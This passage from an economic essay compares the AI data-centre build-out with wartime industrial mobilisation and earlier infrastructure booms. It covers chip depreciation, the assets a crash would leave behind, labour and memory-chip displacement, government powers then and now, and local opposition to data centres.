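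| Second | $17,800 |
| Third | $14,700 |
| Fourth to sixth, at $2.35 an hour | about $12,000 a year |

The chip repaid its cost early in the second year. A buyer who paid the same price but earned only $12,000 a year from the start would need more than three years to recover it, before interest. That buyer would lose money if the chip lasted three years but make a profit if it lasted six.

Rents are strong in 2026 partly because of the shortage. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays. He reconstructed the makeup of Meta's chip fleet from public data, and argues that investors need better information from the companies. A table showing how many chips of each age a company still runs, and what work they do, would settle much of the dispute about chip life.

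After a crash, a new owner who bought an AI chip cheaply would run it as long as its rent covered the running costs. Those costs are about $0.40 an hour for an H100, so its rent could fall 85% from its September level before the owner had reason to switch it off. An analyst named Brightman, quoted in Fortune (2026), counts AI hardware as obsolete once its revenue fails to cover its purchase cost, running costs and the cost of capital. That test is sensible before buying, but the original purchase price doesn't affect which chips would stay in use after a crash.

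New chips also arrive more slowly in a slump. Much of the reason to replace a three-year-old chip is that a better one could use the same scarce power connection. If companies stopped buying, old chips would stay useful for longer, until they broke down or software makers stopped supporting them. Kshirsagar's prediction that two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless" after a crash is probably right about their price, but the chips could still do a great deal of cheap computing for a few years.

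### The yearly cost of wear

Computing equipment accounts for about $27.3 billion, or two-thirds, of the $41 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity. Buildings, cooling and the power connection make up the other $13.7 billion. If those last twenty years, they lose about $0.68 billion in value each year. The computing equipment loses far more, so the total annual loss depends mostly on how long that equipment lasts.

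| Chip life | Equipment, per year | Buildings and power, per year | Total per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $9.11 billion | $0.68 billion | $9.79 billion |
| 5 years | $5.47 billion | $0.68 billion | $6.15 billion |
| 8 years | $3.42 billion | $0.68 billion | $4.10 billion |

An owner who wants to keep a site full of current equipment has to spend roughly this much every year without adding any capacity. For the 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to finish by 2032, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year at today's prices if chips are replaced every five years, and $1.8 trillion if they are replaced every three. The hyperscalers plan to spend a little over $800 billion in total worldwide in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* also finds that small changes in replacement timing change total spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

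These sums overstate what an owner must spend to maintain the same amount of computing, because each new generation of chips does more computing per dollar. The owner could buy fewer chips and leave some of its power capacity unused, though probably not if its rivals were upgrading.

A railway also needs maintenance, but it could survive several years of neglect. If all AI spending stopped for ten years, every chip would be past its useful life, even on the most optimistic evidence, and the buildings and power connections would have ten of their twenty years left. About $6.8 billion of the original $41 billion, or 17%, would remain.

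| Asset | Asset life | Share of cost left after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rail track and steel mills | 40–45 years | 75–78% |
| Power stations of the 1920s and 1930s | 40–50 years | 75–80% |
| Data centre buildings and power connections | 20 years | 50% |
| AI chips and servers | 3–8 years | 0% |
| Complete AI campus | – | 17% |

The figure for the whole campus would be 20% if the buildings lasted 25 years, as Microsoft now assumes, and 25% if they lasted 40 years, Amazon's upper limit. Adding a gas power station would barely change these figures, because a gigawatt of gas plant costs only about $1.1 billion at Berg and Ho's prices.

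A shorter pause would do much less damage. After five years, about as long as the 1873 panic delayed the railways, a quarter of the investment would remain if chips last five years and half if they last eight. These shares measure how much of the original cost has not yet worn out, not how useful the assets are. A half-worn building with a grid connection in Virginia might sell for more than it cost, while a new one in a remote county with no other customers might not sell at all.

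### What became of the surplus fibre

The optical fibre laid in the late 1990s is the usual example of a surplus that turned out well, and its durability explains much of that. At the growth rates people expected in 2002, traffic would have taken five to eleven years to fill the network, but owners could wait because glass lasts for decades. They could also increase a cable's capacity later by replacing the lasers and receivers at each end, without digging up the road again.

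Many of the owners who waited had not built the networks themselves. Kshirsagar describes how Level 3 Communications bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors and Verizon absorbed what remained of WorldCom. Much of the fibre is still in use, and it carried the online shops, cloud software and video that came later. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, five years after WorldCom's bankruptcy.

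Fibre routes and data centres both have a long-lived shell and electronics that the owner replaces every few years. Digging the trench was the expensive part of a fibre route, so a buyer who got it cheaply avoided most of the cost of a network. But in a data centre, Kedrosky argues, the shell is the cheaper part.

### What became of the war plants

In 1945 the US government owned much of the country's newest industrial plant, and under the Surplus Property Act of 1944 it sold or leased most of what it did not want to keep. Prices varied widely. US Steel bought the Geneva steelworks in Utah in 1946 for $47.5 million, less than a quarter of what the government had spent on it. In 1947 Texas Eastern paid $143 million, close to the original cost, for the Big Inch and Little Big Inch, two wartime pipelines that had carried oil from Texas to the Northeast out of reach of submarines. It used them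 for natural gas.

Some sales changed whole industries. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war, and the government sold most of its smelters to Reynolds and Kaiser, which gave Alcoa two large competitors. The Willow Run bomber plant went on to make Kaiser-Frazer cars, and later General Motors transmissions until 2010. The government kept the synthetic rubber plants until 1955. By May 1951, more than three-quarters of the plants it held in reserve were running again or about to be, so a factory could return to work after five idle years. An AI chip left idle that long would probably still run, but it would be several generations out of date.

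*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development and Economic Mobility* (2025), by Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum, examines how the plants affected the places that got them. Companies usually build where business is already good, so simply comparing places with and without factories would be misleading. During the war, however, the government put many large plants outside the main industrial cities for security reasons. Garin and Rothbaum compared the counties that received these plants with similar counties that did not.

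The counties with plants gained relatively well-paid manufacturing jobs and kept them through the postwar decades. Men born there before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5%) more a year as adults, in 2020 dollars, than men from the comparison counties. The gain was larger for the sons of poorer parents. Garin and Rothbaum think the men gained mainly because they could get better jobs as adults, not because they had grown up in richer towns.

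Their method can't show whether the country as a whole gained as much, since some of the jobs might otherwise have gone to other counties. Taylor Jaworski's *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South* (2017) tests whether wartime investment gave the South the push it needed to move from farming to manufacturing, and finds little evidence that it was decisive. The two results are compatible, because a large factory can raise wages around it for decades without being the reason an entire region industrialised.

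The wage gains from the war plants are a poor guide to what a data centre would do for its county. They came from thousands of permanent factory jobs, and a data centre employs few people once it is built. Chip plants are closer to the war plants because they employ more people permanently.

### What AI could leave

New power supply is the part of the build-out most likely to stay useful. McKinsey argues that fibre could only carry data, whereas a power station built for AI can serve other customers or replace one of the ageing coal plants that still provide 15% of American electricity. This applies mainly to plants on the public grid, because a gas engine at a remote data centre is of little use to anyone else unless someone builds a power line to it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of power industry leaders, nearly 60% expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030.

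Sites with grid connections should also keep much of their value, because connections take so long to get. McKinsey expects construction to slow after 2030 as owners put more efficient chips into existing buildings, which would test how reusable those buildings are. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different power and cooling, or even a new building.

Chip plants can also outlive the boom. Their machinery costs more than their buildings and goes out of date for the most advanced work, but manufacturers commonly keep older plants running for decades to make simpler chips for cars and appliances. Unlike out-of-date AI chips, these plants still have customers. Most of the plants that supply the build-out are in Taiwan and South Korea, so those countries would be left with most of them.

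The build-out also trains electricians, cooling specialists and chip technicians. Electricians can move to other construction if there is any. Skills that go unused for long disappear, as the utilities' experience of rapid expansion did. Chip-making skills depend more on a particular employer and would be harder to keep through a long pause.

Open-weight models are the part of the legacy with no earlier equivalent. Kshirsagar suggests that these models, and the research behind them, could take the place of the track and cable that earlier booms left to the public. Weights don't wear out, although the information in them goes out of date. For some years after a crash, there would be plenty of cheap chips to run the models on. After that, users would have to buy new hardware, but they would need less of it if programmers keep finding ways to run the same model with less computing.

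## Labour, government powers and public consent in 1942 and 2026

The American government could build and own the war plants partly because of wartime conditions. Millions of people were unemployed when construction began, officials could order manufacturers to make particular goods, and the armed forces bought the output. The public accepted shortages that most people expected to end with the war.

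### Idle workers in 1940 and 2026

When Roosevelt asked Congress for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, 15.5% of American workers were unemployed, according to *Unemployment Rate for United States*, a monthly series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. In the table below, the wartime figures come from Tassava's history of the war economy and the latest ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

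| Period | Civilian labour force | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 55.6 million | 8.1 million | 14.6% |
| 1942 | 56.4 million | 2.7 million | 4.7% |
| 1944 | 54.6 million | 0.7 million | 1.2% |
| November 2026 | 170.5 million | 6.9 million | 4.0% |

At the 1940 rate, about 25 million Americans would be unemployed today. Some economists think the 1940 figure is too high because it counts people on government work relief as unemployed. Michael Darby counted them as employed and still put unemployment at 5.3 million in the summer of 1940, almost a tenth of the labour force. In the monthly series, the rate fell below 4% in August 1942. The labour market of late 2026 is therefore about as tight as it was when the War Production Board's economists were warning the Army that its orders exceeded what the country could make.

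The unemployed supplied less than half of the extra people the war needed. Between 1940 and 1944, civilian employment rose by 6.4 million and the armed forces grew to about 12 million, while unemployment fell by 7.5 million. The rest came from outside the labour force, including many women and young people. In *Wartime Prosperity*, Higgs objects to calling this a boom, because about 18% of the total labour force was in the armed forces and most of them served under duress.

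The whole economy could grow because people and machines had been idle. Output rose 52% between 1939 and 1944, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a National Defense University history. That increase was nearly as large as the war effort, which took two-fifths of output, so civilians gave up much less than that share suggests.

A data centre can hire an unemployed electrician without taking one from another employer, but when nearly everybody has a job, the electrician usually comes from another site. The data centre's owner has to offer more than the present employer, who must then pay more, wait or give up the project. Until more people learn the trade, some employers will go without electricians, mostly those who can't or won't pay the higher price.

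### Signs of displacement

Construction workers are moving towards data centres. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* that contractors who work on houses cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600. The accounting firm KPMG found that pay at electrical contractors working on non-residential buildings rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter, compared with 2.6% at those that wire houses, the widest gap since at least 2000. Data centre developers also pay for overtime, travel and lodging. Ken Simonson, an economist for a contractors' association, called these labour costs "a minor factor relative to the income potential" of opening sooner. 王 reports that an electrician in Abilene said one local firm had lost 42 electricians in a day.

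Housebuilders complain of shortages more than they did in the boom of 2004–06, when they were starting far more homes. But Simonson blames their slump mainly on high mortgage rates and house prices, and the pay figures support his view. If builders badly wanted the electricians they were losing, they would be raising pay to keep them, but the 2.6% pay rise is smaller than the 3.0% rise in average hourly pay across the private sector over the past year.

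Construction today is short of workers in particular trades and places, whereas the war economy was short of them overall. Total construction spending in June was 3.2% lower than a year earlier, even though the price of building inputs had risen 7.1%, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). Oxford Economics found that building costs in the main data centre markets were rising at about twice the national rate.

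Memory chips are a much clearer case of displacement, because makers could hardly increase supply. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell about 20%, so the cloud companies got most of their extra memory by outbidding the makers of consumer goods.

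Those prices also reduce what the cloud companies get for their money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total spending will rise by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go on everything other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 would go on everything other than memory. The forecast looks too high, since Alphabet puts only about 65% of its investment into all servers and networking, including memory. Even if it is only half right, much of next year's increase in spending will buy no extra construction.

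Economy-wide estimates of displacement vary widely. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Federal Reserve article, reports that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, and that housing's share has fallen as spending on data centres has risen. Data centre and computer investment, as measured by Epoch AI, has risen by about 0.7% of GDP during the boom, or more than $200 billion a year. If total investment kept the same share of GDP, other investment must have lost about that much. That is an upper limit on displacement, because interest rates were already high to fight inflation and would have held back housing anyway.

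Economists at Goldman Sachs think the effect is much smaller. They estimate that AI companies' borrowing has raised other companies' interest costs by 0.05 percentage points and perhaps reduced their investment by $10 billion, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). That estimate covers only borrowing. The same economists found that data centre construction has more than twice the profit margin of other projects, which draws builders away from other work, but Axios gives no total for the buildings this has delayed.

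### Hunt's "World War AI"

Ben Hunt, who writes about markets and politics at Epsilon Theory, makes the strongest case that AI construction will take capital and energy from the rest of the economy, as the Second World War did. In *World War AI* (2025), he calculates that the war cost the United States about $4 trillion in today's money, and that companies plan to spend at least as much on AI over four years. He expects small companies and consumers to struggle to get credit, and data centres to get electricity at first by outbidding other users and later through planned blackouts. He also thinks politicians will use rivalry with China to justify the sacrifice.

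The two efforts are less alike than their equal dollar totals suggest. The war cost nearly three times what the economy produced in 1940, while Hunt puts the AI spending at about 15% of one year's GDP. As evidence on credit, he cites lenders rejecting applications at the highest rate since the New York Federal Reserve's survey began about twelve years earlier. High interest rates explain much of that, and the Goldman Sachs estimate from a year later suggests that AI borrowing had added very little to those rates.

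He forecasts that American data centres will use about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 312.6 in 2025, which means growth of 37% a year. The country's power supply isn't growing nearly fast enough for that, so some planned data centres would probably be delayed before households faced planned blackouts.

Hunt's last point is that the war created millions of jobs, while AI will create no net new ones. So far the evidence is mixed. Household surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics show about 120,000 fewer people in work than a year ago, and unemployment fell only because the labour force shrank by a million. But its survey of employers shows payrolls growing by an average of 67,000 a month in the year to October. Both results are weak compared with the wartime gain of 6.4 million civilian jobs in four years, when the labour force was a third of today's size, but neither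 shows that AI is the cause.

### What wartime officials could order

Car companies were slow to switch to war work in 1940 and 1941. According to Tassava, companies in many industries feared losing customers to competitors that kept making civilian goods. The War Production Board removed that fear by making every company in an industry stop at once, as it did with cars in February 1942. That April it also banned most construction not needed for the war, which freed builders and materials for war plants.

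The board also had to decide which orders suppliers should fill first. Initially, officials gave urgent contracts a priority rating, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones. But the armed forces gave so many contracts the top rating that it did little to identify the most urgent ones, and a rating did not guarantee that there was enough metal to fill the order.

In late 1942 the board's Controlled Materials Plan replaced this ranking with fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency listed what its programmes needed, and the board compared the lists with expected supply to set each agency's share. If the Navy received 100,000 tons of steel for three months, it might allot 5,000 tons to one shipyard, which might pass 500 of those to the company making its boilers. Nobody could pass on more than they had received, so total orders could not exceed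 the country's supply. Almost every weapon contained at least one of the three metals, so the board could control most production without directing every factory.

The Defense Plant Corporation took on the risk of building factories, such as bomber plants, that might have no customers after the war. The government owned each plant and leased it to a company, which did not have to borrow to build it and could often buy it later. The corporation paid for about 2,300 projects this way.

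Other agencies held down prices and raised money. The Office of Price Administration froze many prices at their March 1942 level, and inflation fell from an annual rate of 10.3% in the six months before April 1942 to an average of 3.5% until June 1946. It rose to 28% in the six months after controls ended, so the controls had only delayed some of the inflation. The number of people paying federal income tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and taxes covered about 45% of the war's cost.

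The Army and Navy kept control of their own buying, and Tassava judges the American effort much less centralised than the British or German ones. By May 1943 Roosevelt had put a new agency, the Office of War Mobilization, above the board to settle its disputes.

### What the government can do now

| Task | 1942 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free up workers and materials | Orders to stop making cars and putting up non-essential buildings | High prices and interest rates |
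| Share out scarce supplies | Fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminium | Companies bid against each other |
| Own new plants | Defense Plant Corporation | Minority stakes in some companies |
| Choose sites | Officials approved locations | Companies choose, with some federal land on offer |

Most government measures today make it easier for companies that already want to build. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites, including Paducah, where the uranium plant once had its own power stations. Federal permits are only part of the problem, because counties decide on zoning and state commissions oversee most electricity companies.

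The government has also bought into companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes federal deals that include shares, loans, voting rights and a cut of revenue, mostly in critical minerals, chips and quantum computing. The largest chip deal gave the government about 10% of Intel in 2025 in return for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gives it a share of any profit but little say over what Intel builds. By contrast, the Defense Plant Corporation owned the factory and could decide who used it next.

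Trump has discussed similar stakes with AI companies, though the White House had published no details by July. A Senate bill goes further and would require some AI companies to hand 50% of their shares to a public fund, which would hold seats on their boards and make payments to the public. The Congressional Research Service says companies might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. The bill is mainly meant to share the profits of AI and sets no construction targets.

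The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover how the companies manage risk, but not where they build or who should get scarce memory chips.

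### A buyer and an end

During the war, the government was the single customer. It wanted the output badly and could tax people to pay for it. Today, businesses and individuals buy cloud computing and AI services, and OpenAI and Anthropic still pay for some of their computing with investors' money. The federal government buys some AI services, but far too little to fill the data centres if other customers disappeared. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is closer to a wartime purchase guarantee than anything the government has offered, but it covers only $6.3 billion.

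Spending fell far more abruptly at the end of the war than it would in any likely AI slump. Ramey and Roded report that government purchases, which had reached almost half of GDP, fell by 70% within a year, and 13 million people left the armed forces. The monthly unemployment rate rose only from about 1.5% in August 1945 to a peak of 4.3% the following May, although standard economic models predict a large rise from such a fall in spending. Families had money to spend, partly because 85 million Americans had bought war bonds, and had been unable to buy a new car since 1942.

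An AI slump would remove a much smaller share of spending than the end of the war did, about 3% of GDP at most at present rates. Electricians might move to housing, where Osmonbekov reports an estimate that 1.82 million young households haven't formed because people can't afford their own home. But unlike families in 1945, most of the young adults in that estimate lack savings, so house construction would probably absorb many of those workers only if mortgage rates also fell.

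Nobody can say when the AI build-out will be finished, since each company wants more computing than its rivals. People asked to accept higher bills for it therefore have no clear end to wait for, as people in 1942 had in winning the war.

### Rationing then, ballot measures now

Wartime consent rested partly on pressure. One government poster warned drivers that if they rode alone, they rode with Hitler, and many people bought bonds through automatic wage deductions. But people also got something in return. Wages rose about 65% during the war, and union membership grew from 10.5 million to 14.75 million. Tassava thinks many civilians kept or improved their standard of living, though some economists believe the average fell. Coupon rationing also limited how much of the scarce goods rich families could buy.

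Data centres have much less local support. About 65% of Americans oppose new ones in their own community, according to Phenomenal World, and Maleyev (2026), an economist at KPMG, puts the share among voters at three-quarters. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Almost all went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes were held in places that already had a dispute, so they are a weaker guide to national opinion than the polls.

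Electricity bills are a common complaint. Utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion of increases in 2025, and average bills in Pennsylvania rose 13% in a year, according to Phenomenal World, which adds that the problem began before the data centres came. A study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres there were paying the full cost of their service, but it estimated that building for their future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). In West London, data centres helped to use up the grid's capacity, and in 2022 utilities warned some housing developers that they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

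The people who gain most are often not the people who live nearby. Willow Run employed about 42,000 people at its peak, while Meta expected about 500 permanent jobs at Hyperion when it announced the campus in 2024. That is roughly one job for every $160 million that a complete 2 GW site would cost. Construction creates far more jobs, but they are temporary. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) describes union members who have plenty of work and overtime but are at odds with communities trying to block the projects.

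Local opposition has not stopped the build-out, because many projects are already approved. Maleyev expects the greater risk to come in 2028 and later. In the short run, companies that fear new limits may hurry to finish current projects, which would worsen the shortage of electricians.

### Which conditions a government could supply

Expanding the workforce would take the longest. Meta plans to spend $115 million this year on training electricians, welders and other trades, and Google has promised $50 million, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. About a fifth of American electricians are over 55, so many of the new ones will replace people who retire. The construction industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026, mostly to replace retirees, according to an estimate that 王 cites. Admitting more foreign workers would be quicker, and the drawbacks would be mainly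 political. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement shrank the building workforce between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes and new-home prices rose 12–17% within three years, while construction wages did not rise.

Congress could restore something like the Controlled Materials Plan, and the Defense Production Act was written to let presidents put defence orders first. But rationing works best for goods made at home. The War Production Board could ration American steel, whereas Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's memory chips in South Korea. An American order would apply to Micron, but the foreign companies could sell to whoever paid most. The order would also take memory from phone and computer makers, much as prices already do.

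The government could be the buyer if it were willing to pay. With chips that last five years, a gigawatt of data centre loses about $6.15 billion of value a year. A government that rented 20 GW, about what the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 would build, would have to pay about $123 billion a year to cover that loss, before power and other costs. That is almost exactly what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, scaled to today's economy. The government would also have to find a use for the computing.

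Winning public consent may cost less. Ireland, where data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they ask for, so their owners pay for more of the strain they cause. In the United States, Phenomenal World proposes a tax on data centres' electricity that would raise about $10 billion a year. Shared among the country's roughly 130 million households, the money would come to a little over $6 a month each, less than half of the lowest estimate for Virginia. Households would get much more if the money went only to places near data centres, but members of Congress from everywhere else would have less reason to vote for the tax.
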